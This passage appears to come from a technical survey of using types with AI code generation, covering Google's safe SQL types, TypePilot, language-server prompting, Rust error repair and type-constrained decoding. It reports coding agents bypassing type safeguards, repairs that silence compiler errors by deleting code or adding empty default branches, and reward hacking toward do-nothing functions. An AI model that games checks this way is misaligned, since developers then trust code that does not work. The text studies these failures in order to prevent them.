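There is no other way to build a `TrustedSqlString`, so P holds for every value of that type. Experts only have to check one small module, and the type checker covers the rest of the program. Without the type, someone would have to establish P everywhere the program runs a query, and often in the functions that call that code too.

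This works only if developers cannot bypass the module. Google's automated checks block direct use of the risky database function and point the developer to the safe one. Security specialists review any module that needs the risky function before adding it to a list of exceptions that they control. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes the same approach to preventing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another person's browser. The idea has also spread beyond Google. A talk at the engineering conference @Scale covered ways to extend Python's type checkers to catch security flaws.

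Kern writes that the hundreds of Google applications using the safe database functions have had no reported SQL injection flaw in more than a decade. Hundreds of web applications built on the hardened frameworks together average less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. These are Google's own figures, there was no control group, and some flaws may have gone unreported. Still, the SQL injection record is strong evidence that the approach works, because such flaws remain common elsewhere.

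The method has a gap that matters more for AI-written code. A programmer could look up each character of a customer's text in a table of constants and assemble a `TrustedSqlString` one character at a time, which would type-check and bring the flaw back. Kern considers this a minor problem at Google because trusted developers would see that such code is inappropriate. He designed the approach for well-intentioned authors who make mistakes, not for malicious ones. A coding agent fits neither description well, since it may try whatever compiles without being malicious, as agents' frequent use of `any` suggests. A team should therefore not assume that an agent will avoid such workarounds.

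### How TypePilot works

At Google, experts write the types. Sternfeld and colleagues tried having the model write them instead, after finding that models could not reliably write code for Stainless, the Scala verifier. Their TypePilot system makes three separate calls to the same model, first to write the code, then to list its weaknesses, and finally to rewrite it with Scala types. The second call describes the weaknesses in words only, and the third receives the task, the first draft and that description.

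They tested it on nine small tasks. Four concerned unsuitable inputs: averaging ages, computing a Fibonacci number, multiplying matrices, and matrix convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) over a larger grid. (The paper lists factorials as a task, but its results report ages instead.) The other five concerned injection: greeting a user on a web page, displaying comments, searching for a file, pinging a computer on a network, and building a redirect address.

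For comparison, they gave each model the task alone, and then the task with a reminder to write safe code. The paper names six models, but the result tables cover only three, all specialised for code and released in 2023 or 2024. The researchers graded the programs by hand. Counting partial passes as failures, the results were:

| Test | Model | Task alone | With reminder | TypePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
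| Unusual inputs (of 10) | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| | CodeLlama 70B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Injection (of 5) | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | CodeLlama 70B | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0 | 2 | 5 |

TypePilot did best for every model in both groups. The three methods did equally well on five further checks, which tested ordinary inputs. Qwen and DeepSeek passed all five, and CodeLlama passed three.

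Safer code did not always work. On the injection tasks, all 15 programs from the plain prompt compiled and worked, but only one resisted injection. With TypePilot, 14 programs resisted injection, and 12 of those also worked fully. With the reminder, five programs resisted injection and worked fully. DeepSeek's web greeting with TypePilot, for example, got the full score for resisting injection but failed the check on correctness and compilation.

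Sternfeld and colleagues also compared TypePilot with Self-Planning, in which a model writes a plan before writing the code. They told the model to think about security here too. TypePilot did better on both groups of tasks, with the largest difference for Qwen. The plans often included general remarks about security, but the code rarely contained a concrete protection.

### How much of the gain comes from types

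The single-prompt comparison already included a reminder to use Scala's type system, which suggested the same features as TypePilot's final prompt. TypePilot added a written list of vulnerabilities and a second attempt at the code. Its advantage over the reminder is therefore evidence that criticism and revision help, but provides little evidence about the effect of types.

Self-Planning doesn't show whether types are responsible for TypePilot's results either, because its model plans before writing any code and never reviews a draft. TypePilot still needs to be compared with a three-call pipeline whose last prompt asks the model to fix the vulnerabilities but does not mention types. If that pipeline did as well as TypePilot, types would be unnecessary for these results, although they might still protect the code when someone changes it later. In some of TypePilot's own programs, CodeLlama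 dealt with a vulnerability without using types, which suggests that types may not be necessary.

The sample is also small. Each score appears to be based on one program per model, task and method, and models often write different code when given the same prompt twice. The differences on injection are probably too large to be due to chance alone. The ranking of the models is much less certain. Newer models may well handle negative ages without help.

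Some of the marks are questionable too. The plain version of `averageAge` passed the empty-list check by returning 0, a behaviour Sternfeld and colleagues criticise elsewhere in the paper. CodeLlama's convolution function gave wrong answers for ordinary grids under every method, yet it accounted for three of the model's six passes on unusual inputs under TypePilot.

TypePilot never returns compiler errors to the model, so a program that fails to compile stays broken. Each task took about 45 seconds on four high-end graphics processors and emitted nearly three times as much carbon as a single prompt. Running a compiler would have added little to the time or emissions.

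### The file-search example

An appendix to the paper presents a file-search program as an example of the danger that TypePilot removes. The plain version takes a file name from the user and runs the Unix program `find`. Sternfeld and colleagues describe it as open to shell injection, but the code they print does not support this. Its central step is:

```scala
Seq("find", ".", "-name", filename).!
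```

Shell injection needs a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If this code passed a shell the command as one line of text, a user could enter `x; rm notes.txt`, and the shell would treat the part after the semicolon as a second command. Instead, the code passes the file name as a separate item in a list, a form that the documentation for Scala's *ProcessBuilder* recommends for keeping a name with spaces in one piece. Scala runs such commands through Java's process classes, and according to the Java coding rules from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), Java's `Runtime.exec` starts a program directly, without a shell. On a Unix system, `find` would look for a file called `x; rm notes.txt`.

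The paper also warns that a name such as `../..` could let an attacker reach other folders. But the search starts in the current folder, and according to the GNU manual for `find`, `-name` compares only the last part of a path, so a pattern containing a slash never matches anything. The printed program does have a bug, because it runs the search twice, but it doesn't have the flaws the paper attributes to it. Sternfeld and colleagues marked all three models' plain versions of this task as vulnerable, so if the printed program is one of them, at least one of those marks is wrong.

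TypePilot's version adds a `Filename` type whose smart constructor accepts only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. The constructor checks the characters at run time, although the paper claims that unsafe inputs are rejected at compile time. The compiler rejects only code that passes a plain string instead of a `Filename`. The rule also blocks harmless names that contain a space, such as `tax return.pdf`.

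More seriously, the `Filename` constructor is public, so any code can skip the check by writing `new Filename("../..")`. The published `Age` type has the same flaw, since `ValidAge(-5)` builds an invalid age directly. Both types use Scala's `sealed` keyword, which stops other files from adding new kinds of age or file name but not from creating values of the existing kinds.

Making the constructor private fixes most of this, but older versions of Scala still automatically give such a type a public `copy` method, which can copy a valid value with a different number and skip the check. *Removing `copy` operation from case classes with private constructors*, a proposal on Scala's developer forum, pointed out that this defeats the purpose of the private constructor. Scala 3 makes `copy` private as well. A model trained on older code may apply the wrong rule, and a reviewer could easily miss the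 difference.

### Who should write the types

Models seem to need prompting before they write types that encode safety rules. Scalac, a Scala consultancy, complains that AI writes Scala as if it were Java and leaves the type system largely unused. That is one firm's opinion, but it is consistent with the plain integers in TypePilot's first drafts.

A type checker cannot check whether the rule in a type is right. In TypePilot, one model writes the code, lists its vulnerabilities and chooses the rules. The upper limit of 120 in the `Age` type was apparently Qwen's own choice, and it is too low, because Jeanne Calment of France lived to 122. A program that drops invalid ages would leave her out of the average without reporting an error. The list of vulnerabilities can be wrong too. For the redirect task, Qwen warned that a page name could send users to a malicious site, but the address it gave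 as an example still led to the original site.

A second author helps because two people are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a rule misses some case 10 per cent of the time, and the code mishandles that case 10 per cent of the time. Both mistakes will happen together 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but can do so up to 10 per cent of the time if they come from the same misunderstanding. Separate calls to the same model are separate attempts, but they share the model's systematic errors, so the true figure probably lies in between.

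Having people write every type would use up much of the time that AI saves. Google's arrangement takes less work because a small team maintains the types that thousands of developers use. Similarly, a person on a software team can write or review the few types that encode safety rules and let coding agents write the code that uses them. `Age` and its smart constructor take six lines, far fewer than the code that might depend on them. The reviewer may still overlook the limit of 120, but the rule is in one place, where someone who knows the subject can question it.

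A post on Scala's developer forum, *The role of the Scala language and compiler and tooling*, predicts that generating code will take very little effort, while establishing trust in it will still take a lot. It suggests that generated code may eventually need a proof that it meets its specification, which raises the question of what the specification is. A reviewed set of types is a partial answer for the properties that types can express.

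The review has to cover the whole module that defines a type. Kern gives this advice for any module that protects a safety rule, because code anywhere inside it can break the rule. If an agent adds a second constructor to `Age` without the range check, every function that relies on the type can receive an out-of-range age, and the type checker reports no error in any of them. Agents should therefore be free to use `Age` anywhere but need a person's approval to change the file that defines it.

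## Giving the model type information and error messages

A reviewed type such as `Age` protects a program only if the code uses it, and a language model needs information about the type to use it. A team can put the relevant definitions in the prompt before the model writes code, then give it the type checker's errors afterwards. Both techniques require only prompting, so they work with any model, including one accessed through an API that doesn't expose token probabilities.

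### Finding the definitions a model needs

The definitions and errors usually come from a language server, a program that analyses a codebase in the background and responds to requests from a code editor. For example, the editor sends a request when a programmer hovers over a name to see its type. Microsoft's Language Server Protocol (LSP) standardises the format of the messages, so one server works with many editors. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) counts 302 servers and 65 clients on the protocol's website.

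Blinn and colleagues used a language server to build prompts. Their main example is EmojiPaint, a small web application in which the user picks an emoji and stamps it on a grid. A `Model` holds the application's current state, an `Action` describes what the user just did, and a function called `update` works out the new state. Here is a shortened version in TypeScript:

```typescript
// types.ts
type Emoji = string;
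type Row = number;
type Col = number;
type Grid = Emoji[][];
type Model = [Grid, Emoji, Emoji[]];   // canvas, chosen emoji, palette
type Action =
  | { kind: "SelectEmoji"; emoji: Emoji }
  | { kind: "StampEmoji"; row: Row; col: Col }
  | { kind: "ClearGrid" };

// update.ts
// Update the EmojiPaint app model based on an action
function update(model: Model, action: Action): Model {
  // gap to fill
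}
```

In one attempt without these definitions, GPT-4 invented actions called `Paint`, `Clear` and `Undo`, which would be reasonable in a paint program but do not exist in this one. The language server can supply the missing facts in four steps:

1. Find the expected type. The gap is in a function that returns a `Model`, so the missing code must produce a `Model`. It can use the two arguments, `model` and `action`.
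2. Follow the definitions. `Model` leads to `Grid` and `Emoji`, and `Action` leads to `Row` and `Col`. The search stops at built-in types such as `string`.
3. List the types that the new code will probably have to build. These are `Model` and its parts: `Grid`, `Emoji` and a list of `Emoji`. Plain built-in types don't count, because too many library functions return them.
4. Look through the names in scope for values of those types and functions that return them. Rank them and copy up to ten headers into the prompt. A header gives a function's name and types without its body.

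For EmojiPaint, the last step finds `clearGrid`, which takes and returns a `Grid`, along with `updateGrid`, `fillRowInGrid` and the application's starting state. In the notation of typing judgements, the server has found the type T of the missing expression and the part of the environment Γ most likely to help build it. The language model then writes the expression, whereas InSynth searched Γ for a complete one.

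A common alternative, vector retrieval, searches the codebase for fragments that resemble the text around the cursor. It works in any language, but a large application may contain several types called `Model`, and you can't tell from resemblance which one this `update` function uses. A language server identifies the right one by following the language's rules about which definition a name refers to.

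### How much the definitions help

Blinn and colleagues tested the method mainly in Hazel, a research programming environment that inserts typed holes automatically, so it can type-check even unfinished programs. Models had seen almost no Hazel code, so each prompt began with a short tutorial. The test set, MVUBench, has five small applications: EmojiPaint, a to-do list, a room-booking system, a playlist manager and a password checker. The researchers wrote them from scratch so that no model could have memorised them.

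GPT-4 wrote each application's `update` function 20 times under each condition, and the results were scored with 10 to 15 tests per application. In conditions that allowed corrections, GPT-4 received the checker's errors and could try again up to twice. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed.

| Information in the prompt | Hazel | Hazel, with corrections | TypeScript | TypeScript, with corrections |
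|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function header and comment only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus helper headers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plus type definitions | 12 | 34 | 53 | 63 |
| Plus both | 48 | 76 | 73 | 80 |
| Plus vector retrieval | 10 | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| Plus all the application's code | 54 | 79 | 70 | 76 |

The type definitions mattered most. Without them, GPT-4 failed nearly every test, even when it had the helper functions or the error messages. Error messages alone did not help, probably because an error can show that `Paint` is not a valid action without showing which actions are valid.

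Adding helper headers made a large difference once the definitions were included. Without the headers, GPT-4 called functions that did not exist, such as `Grid.stamp`. The headers helped less in TypeScript, where GPT-4 was better at writing the missing logic itself. Corrections also helped less there, because GPT-4 was already good at the syntax.

GPT-4 could sometimes fix an error even when the error message was inaccurate. In one Hazel program, it used `match`, a keyword from the related language OCaml, instead of Hazel's `case`. The resulting message was about unmatched delimiters and a possibly mistyped arrow. GPT-4 fixed the keyword anyway, perhaps because the tutorial was still in the prompt.

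StarCoder2-15B, a much smaller open model, also needed the type definitions. Its TypeScript score rose from 1 per cent to 17 per cent with definitions, and to 42 per cent with both definitions and headers. In Hazel, its score rose from 1 per cent to 15 per cent with definitions, and to 23 per cent with both. But the headers lowered its score on the Hazel to-do list from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, because it used helpers that had the right type but did the wrong thing. Having the right type is only weak evidence that a function is relevant, and smaller models may be worse at ignoring irrelevant functions.

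The study provides less evidence on whether types are the best way to choose context. Including all of an application's code worked about as well as including only the server's selection, but the applications were tiny. Their full code averaged 1,370 characters and the selection averaged 890, so there was little to leave out. Testing the method properly would require a large codebase.

Vector retrieval did badly partly because one fragment from the to-do list, which mentions `Model` twice, turned up for every task, so GPT-4 often tried to write a to-do list. This is a realistic kind of mistake, but the researchers used a very simple form of vector retrieval. They also chose the TypeScript headers by hand, following Hazel's procedure, because they found no direct way to get the names in scope from the TypeScript language server.

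Good context also reduced the tokens and time needed for corrections. In Hazel, an attempt with type definitions, headers and corrections used 3,593 tokens and took 18 seconds on average. Without the headers, it used 5,757 tokens and took 33 seconds, and the results were much worse. A team that already returns errors to its model may therefore save money by adding definitions to the prompt.

### What coding agents get from language servers

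LSP has no request that returns everything a language model should know before filling a gap in the code. To find the expected type in TypeScript, Blinn and colleagues had to put a call to a dummy function in the gap and request the type the server displays when a programmer hovers over it. This fails in some positions, such as next to a plus sign.

ChatLSP is a proposed extension to the Language Server Protocol with five requests. Four return the expected type, the relevant type definitions, the relevant headers and an error report for the model. The fifth returns a tutorial for languages that models don't know well. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* also argues for custom requests, such as one to find out which names are valid where the model will write.

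Coding agents have mostly adopted the ordinary Language Server Protocol instead. In mid-2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code described plugins that connect the agent to a language server. After every edit, the server reports type errors, missing imports and syntax errors, which Claude can fix in the same turn. Claude can also look up a name's definition, type and uses. The user has to install the language server separately, and a badly configured one may report errors that aren't there.

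Other agents differ in whether they return errors at all:

- GitHub lists nine language-server operations for its Copilot CLI agent, including finding a definition and renaming a function everywhere. None of the nine reports errors.
- Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* describes how the Hermes agent returns the errors that the latest edit introduced, so older problems don't distract the model.
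- Docker's agent comes with instructions to find every use of a name before changing it, and to check for errors after every change.
- OpenCode's *LSP Servers* describes error feedback too. But version 2 of the program did not yet support language servers in mid-2026, and OpenCode advised users to have the agent run the project's own type checker.

Any agent that can use a terminal can run the type checker as an ordinary command. A language server gives faster feedback on each edit, but the agent should still run the full check at the end, with the project's strict settings.

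Research agents use language servers mainly to move around a codebase. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with two language-server tools for navigation and four for editing. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives its agent a similar tool for navigation.

GitHub also claims in its documentation that language servers save tokens. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) found that many tool makers made this claim but hardly any had measured the savings. Xu compared a language server with plain text search, using three Claude models and a few small codebases.

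The first task was to name the files that had to change to fix a reported problem. The strongest model, Opus 4.8, always succeeded with either tool and used 6 per cent more tokens with the language server. Sonnet 4.6 used 118 per cent more. Only Haiku 4.5, the weakest, used fewer tokens with the language server, by 26 per cent. When Opus had both tools, it never used the language server.

The second task was to list every call to a given function. With text search, 76 per cent of the places Opus listed were real calls, and the rest were comments or unrelated code containing the same word. With the language server, every place it listed was a real call. Opus missed about a third of the real calls with either tool. The language server helped most with functions whose names were easily confused with other text, and made no difference for a distinctive name such as `decodeBase64`.

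The agent also had to rename functions across several files. It always succeeded with text search, but succeeded only 67 per cent of the time with a language server that returned only locations, and 83 per cent when the server also returned the surrounding lines. The remaining failures came from an old name in a comment, which the language server rightly does not treat as a use of the function. An outdated comment doesn't break a program, so text search's advantage is smaller than these rates suggest.

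More worryingly, a freshly started server could give incomplete results without warning. Pyright returned only 1 of the 14 references to a function until something had opened the other files. An agent that relied on this list would leave the other 13 unchanged.

The samples were small, and Xu did not test error feedback, expected types or the protocol's own rename operation. Still, the results suggest why the zeros in the MVUBench table don't reflect how a modern agent would perform. An agent that can search will usually find `type Model =` on its own. A language server should help most when several definitions share a name, or when the agent needs an expression's type and the code doesn't state it.

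### Repairing errors in rounds

A model with all the right definitions can still make type errors, and someone or something has to fix them. Deligiannis, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs*, describe RustAssistant, a tool that repairs Rust programs as follows:

1. Run the compiler and choose one of the errors it reports.
2. Build a prompt from the error message and the 50 lines of code on either side of each place the message mentions.
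3. Ask the model for a list of changes, each with the original lines and their replacements. Reject any change whose original lines don't match the file.
4. Apply the changes and compile again. If they caused new errors, fix those too.
5. Give up if the errors stop changing or if there have been too many different ones. In that case, restore the code from before the repair and move on to the next error.

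One example shows why a single round is often not enough. A function looked up a value in a table protected by a lock and returned a reference to that value. The Rust compiler rejected the function because the lock would open when the function ended, even though the caller might still be using the value. GPT-4 made the function return a shared pointer instead. The compiler then reported a new error because the table's declaration still had the old type. GPT-4 changed the declaration in the next round, and the program compiled.

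The tool can also request five answers per round and keep the one that leaves the fewest errors. GPT-4 repaired the following numbers of programs:

| Programs | What counted as repaired | One answer per round | Five answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 small programs, one per type of error | Compiles and passes a test | 249 (92%) | 250 (93%) |
| 50 programs from Stack Overflow | Compiles and passes a test | 37 (74%) | 36 (72%) |
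| 182 commits from popular libraries | Compiles | 99 (54%) | 134 (74%) |

Using five answers instead of one helped a lot only in the last row, where a program just had to compile. Choosing the answer with the fewest errors selects for code that the compiler accepts, and the first two rows show little evidence that it also selects for correct code. But success rates in those rows were already high with one answer, so there was less room to improve.

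Successful repairs took up to 6 rounds for the small programs and up to 15 for the Stack Overflow ones, which would mean 75 answers at five per round. Blinn and colleagues stopped after two rounds because further rounds brought little improvement, but their programs were short and had few places where one change could require another. Because a fixed limit suits some tasks better than others, it makes more sense to stop when the errors no longer change, as RustAssistant does, and keep a fixed limit as a backstop. Without such a rule, an agent can use up its context on attempts that make no progress, as Ronacher's agents did with elaborate TypeScript types.

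The details of the loop mattered as much as the model. GPT-3.5 repaired 55 of the 182 commits when asked for a list of changes, but only 18 when asked to return whole revised passages, because it kept changing unrelated code. The tool fixed 414 of 925 individual errors when it tracked which new errors came from which repair, but only 46 without that tracking, because it would get stuck on one error and make more and more changes.

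GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models probably repair more programs in fewer rounds. The findings about types of failure will probably stay accurate longer than the measured rates. GPT-4 sometimes made half of a correct repair and never finished it, or made a change in one round and reversed it in the next. In other cases the repair needed a new library, and RustAssistant couldn't edit the file that lists a program's libraries.

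### Repairs that hide the problem

A repair that compiles can be worse than one that fails, because the compiler no longer reports an error. One of RustAssistant's test programs contained the line `val <<= 2.0`. The operator `<<=` shifts a number's binary digits to the left, and Rust doesn't allow it on floating-point numbers. GPT-4 replaced it with multiplication, `val *= 2.0`, and the program compiled. But shifting by two places multiplies a number by four, so the repaired program gave half the intended answer.

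With five answers per round, 264 of the small programs compiled after repair, but 14 of those (5 per cent) failed their test. Of the 43 Stack Overflow programs that compiled after repair, 7 (16 per cent) failed. The library commits had no such tests, so Deligiannis and colleagues inspected all 134 repaired ones by hand. They judged that 9 (7 per cent) behaved differently from the developers' version. In a few of these, GPT-4 had deleted code or rewritten functions unrelated to the error.

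Incomplete case distinctions caused some of the other differences, and the same problem is easy to reproduce in EmojiPaint. Suppose the first draft of `update` handles two of the three actions and forgets `ClearGrid`. With strict settings, TypeScript reports that the function may end without returning a `Model`. The shortest repair is one line:

```typescript
switch (action.kind) {
  case "SelectEmoji":
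    return [model[0], action.emoji, model[2]];
  case "StampEmoji":
    return [updateGrid(model[0], action.row, action.col, model[1]), model[1], model[2]];
  default:
    return model;   // removes the error, and the "clear" button does nothing
}
```

The program is now well-typed and uses no casts, so the usual bans on escape hatches wouldn't catch it. The `default` line also means that if someone adds a fourth action, the checker will no longer report that `update` doesn't handle it.

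A repair can also weaken a guarantee without changing the program's current behavior. In one library, a function marked `const`, meaning Rust can run it while compiling, called a function without that mark. The developer fixed this by marking the second function `const` too, but RustAssistant removed the mark from the first function, so other code could no longer rely on running it at compile time.

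In *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of 159 studies, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that whenever a language model changes code directly, the result needs a separate check. For type repairs, the most obvious check is the existing tests. The prompt can also forbid known shortcuts, as RustAssistant's does with `unsafe`. A reviewer should look especially for deleted code, new `default` branches and weaker declarations, because these can remove a type error without fixing its cause.

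### Repairing or starting again

Each repair uses a call to the model that could instead produce a fresh attempt. If, for example, 60 per cent of fresh attempts pass the type checker and attempts are independent, three attempts give a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) that at least one passes. One attempt followed by up to two repairs is worth using only if it has a higher chance of success. If the prompt lacks a definition that every attempt needs, fresh attempts won't help, but repairs may not either.

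In Hazel, an attempt with full context and corrections used almost as many tokens as two attempts without corrections. Trying twice and keeping a version that type-checked might therefore have produced some of the gain from 48 to 76 per cent, but Blinn and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) made such comparisons for tools that check for poor style, complexity and security flaws. Each method used the same number of model calls. Compared with the simpler method of generating several programs and keeping the best, the feedback loop did better only on the number of issues reported by its own analysis tool. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the loop's programs lower for every model tested. The loop also lowered scores on one set of programming exercises by up to 9.94 percentage points, but had no clear effect on recent contest problems.

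These results may not carry over to type errors. A type error identifies a definite inconsistency, so it gives the model more useful information than a style warning does. For a long program with one small error, repair almost certainly takes less compute than starting again. For a short function, a team could reasonably try both with the same compute budget and compare the results on hidden tests.

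### Using the type checker as a training reward

Error messages in a prompt affect only that conversation. Developers can make the effect permanent with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many programs, each one gets an automatic score, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. A compiler can provide that score with little computation and without human-written tests.

Xu describes a 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, that uses language server reports to reward a model for intermediate steps as well as for the finished program. It argues that compilers and language servers already compute the information that training needs, but present it in a form made for people using an editor. Xu's own results give another reason for such training. If agents ignore an available language server, training them to recognise when it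 is useful may be more effective than adding more tools.

The danger is that a program can compile without doing anything useful. This version of `update` is well-typed:

```typescript
function update(model: Model, action: Action): Model {
  return model;
}
```

A do-nothing function passes the type checker but ignores everything the user does. Suppose that when a model makes a serious attempt, 80 per cent of its programs pass the checker and 48 per cent also pass the tests. If the reward is 1 for passing the checker and 0 otherwise, serious attempts earn 0.80 on average and the do-nothing function earns 1.00, so training would push the model towards writing the do-nothing function.

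If the reward is 0.2 for passing the checker and another 0.8 for passing the tests, serious attempts earn an average of 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.48, or about 0.54. The do-nothing function earns only 0.2, provided it fails the tests, so the model no longer gains by writing empty functions. A program that is well-typed but wrong still earns some reward, which helps early in training when few programs pass the tests.

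This has happened with other automatic scores. Kadam's review of 628 studies found cases where models trained on a single measure of code quality learned to produce trivial code. In Kadam's own experiments, the training methods and the feedback loop clearly beat generating several programs and keeping the best one, but only on the issue counts from their own analysis tools. Anyone who trains a model on type-checker results should therefore measure success with something else, such as tests that the model never sees during training.

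## Blocking ill-typed code as it is written

Error messages reach a model only after it has made a mistake, and by then the rest of the program may depend on that mistake. Type-constrained decoding acts earlier by blocking tokens that can't lead to a well-typed program. Mündler and colleagues built such a system for a large part of TypeScript, and it doesn't require extra model training.

### Programs that can still become valid

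Let L be the set of valid programs in a language, meaning those that follow both its grammar and its typing rules. The prefix language of L, written Lᵖ, contains every text that could still grow into a valid program:

Lᵖ = { s | there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

The added text s′ may be empty, so finished programs belong to Lᵖ too. A completion engine is a procedure that decides whether a text belongs to Lᵖ.

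An ordinary type checker can't serve as a completion engine, because it decides whether a text belongs to L. Here are two unfinished versions of the last line of `is_int`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string:

```typescript
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num,
```

The first version can still become valid, for example if the model continues with `.toString()`, but the second can't, because the comma ends the argument while it is still a number. TypeScript's compiler rejects both because they lack closing brackets. Making the compiler ignore missing brackets wouldn't distinguish them, because it would then report the same type error in both.

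### Earlier systems checked grammar or member names

The first constrained decoders for code enforced only grammar. A grammar describes how to build each construct regardless of the surrounding code, so these decoders could require a closing bracket but couldn't check types. They would accept `parseInt(num, 10)` even if `num` had become a number two lines earlier, although `parseInt` expects a string. Few compilation errors in model-written TypeScript are syntax errors, so enforcing grammar alone could not remove many of them.

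Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, went further with a method called monitor-guided decoding. A monitor is a small program that watches the model's output and waits for a trigger. In their main version, the trigger is a dot after an object, as in `server.`, where the name of one of the object's fields or methods must follow. The monitor then works like this:

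1. It requests the valid names from a language server.
2. It blocks every token that doesn't fit the beginning of one of those names. If the names are `getName`, `getNode` and `size`, the model may write `get`.
3. After each token, it removes the names that no longer fit. After `get`, only `Name` and `Node` remain.
4. When the model has finished a name, the monitor goes back to waiting.

In one Java example, the object's type was defined in another file, and the model SantaCoder used two members, `host` and `port`, that did not exist. With the monitor, it used members that did. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 1,420 unfinished methods from 100 Java projects, all published after the models' training data ended. With six attempts per task, the monitor raised SantaCoder's compilation rate from 60 to 73 per cent. The much larger text-davinci-003 reached 63 per cent without a monitor.

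This kind of monitor would miss the mistake in `parseInt(num, 10)`, because no dot follows `num`. It would also allow `parseInt(num.valueOf(), 10)`, because `valueOf` is a real member of numbers, even though it returns another number. Agrawal and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce other rules, such as the right number of arguments, but each rule needs its own trigger and analysis. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) found in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that when a single token contains the end of a valid name followed by something invalid, the monitor may accept the whole token.

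### The sample-and-check loop

Type-constrained decoding applies a completion engine to every token. The loop is short:

```python
def generate(prompt, program, engine):
    while True:
        probs = model(prompt + program)      # one probability per token
        while True:
            token = sample(probs)
            if token == END:
                if engine.is_valid(program):             # is it in L?
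                    return program
            elif engine.can_finish(program + token):     # is it in the prefix language?
                program = program + token
                break
            probs[token] = 0                             # refuse this token
            probs = rescale(probs)                       # make the rest add up to 1
```

Without the inner loop and its checks, this would be ordinary generation. The program starts empty or as a function header from the prompt. Every token the loop adds keeps the text in Lᵖ, and the loop returns only programs in L. By induction, any program it returns is valid.

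The inner loop always finds a valid token. If the text is in Lᵖ, either the program is already complete or some character can follow, and a model's vocabulary includes all the common single characters as tokens.

Suppose that after `parseInt(num` the model gives the comma a probability of 0.90, the closing bracket 0.06, the dot 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.01. The software will probably draw the comma first. The engine rejects it, and rescaling raises the bracket to 0.60 and the dot to 0.30. If the software then draws the bracket, the engine rejects that too, and the dot rises to 0.75. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the software still chooses among the valid ones in proportion to the model's original probabilities.

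Many earlier systems checked the whole vocabulary at each step, blocked the invalid tokens and then drew once. A given valid token is equally likely to be chosen under either method, but blocking first requires running the engine on every token in the vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues tried this with their type engine, every task hit the five-minute time limit. Drawing a token before checking it is much faster because the first draw is usually valid. The engine accepted the first draw for 99.4 per cent of tokens with the small model Gemma 2 2B and 99.9 per cent with the 27B version. Li and colleagues also found that drawing first was more than three times as fast as the alternatives they tried.

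### Prefix automata

The completion engine is the difficult part. Mündler and colleagues built theirs from an automaton, a procedure that reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records what the text so far could be, such as "inside the first argument of `parseInt`". When the automaton is in an accepting state, the text so far is a complete program.

Text can be ambiguous, so the automaton may be in several states at once. If `num` and `numText` are both variables, the letters `num` could be the whole of one name or the start of the other. The automaton keeps both states until further characters rule one out.

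A prefix automaton has one additional property: from every state it can reach, some further text leads to an accepting state. It never enters a dead end. This makes the completion engine simple. It reads the text and reports that the program can still be finished if at least one state is left. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose some text s′ completes s. Then the automaton has a path through the whole program, and the first part of that path reads s. At least one state is therefore left after s.
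- Suppose at least one state is left after s. By the prefix property, some text leads from that state to an accepting state, and that text completes s.

An automaton that allowed dead ends would fail in the second direction. If it checked the types of a call's arguments only at the closing bracket, it would still have a state left after `parseInt(num,`, even though no valid program starts that way.

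Small prefix automata can be combined into larger ones. The basic automaton reads a fixed piece of text such as `return`. Combined automata can read any of several alternatives, one part followed by another, or any number of repetitions of a part. A combined automaton keeps the prefix property as long as each part of a sequence has at least one valid text.

Types come in because the software creates states as it reads and attaches information to them. A state carries the environment Γ, the type that the current position requires, and the return type of the surrounding function. Three examples show how the automaton uses this information:

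- An existing name must come from Γ. After `numb`, no state is left unless some name in Γ begins with those letters.
- A new variable needs a new name. If `num` already exists, `let num` is still allowed because it could become `let num2`, but a colon directly after `num` is not.
- A function must return a value on every path. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that looked for a number's largest divisor in a loop and returned it from inside the loop. The model then tried to close the function, although the loop finds nothing for a negative number. The engine refused the closing brace, and the model added `return 1;`.

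The automaton reads characters, so token boundaries don't matter. If a token begins with valid characters but later ones are invalid, the automaton has no states left by the token's last character, and the engine rejects the whole token.

### Searching for the required type

An argument's type can change until the argument is complete, so the engine must work out which types an unfinished expression could still have. It does this in two stages.

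First, it finds the derivable types. These are the types the expression could have if the model finished the current piece, such as a name, and added no operator, call or member access. Suppose the environment contains `num`, a number, and `numText`, a string:

| Unfinished expression | How the current piece could end | Derivable types |
|---|---|---|
| `num` | `num` or `numText` | `number`, `string` |
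| `"5` | `"5"`, `"50"` and so on | `string` |
| `num.toS` | `num.toString` | `() => string` |
| `parseInt(` | a complete call | `number` |

The type `() => string` belongs to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string.

Next, the engine checks whether any derivable type can lead to the required one. It searches a graph in which each node is a type and each edge is something the model could add to the expression:

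- An operator leads to the type of its result. Multiplication leads from `number` back to `number`, and a comparison leads to `boolean`.
- A member access leads to the type of the member. For a number, `.toString` leads to `() => string`.
- A call leads from a function type to the type that the function returns.

The search follows one path as far as it can before trying another:

```python
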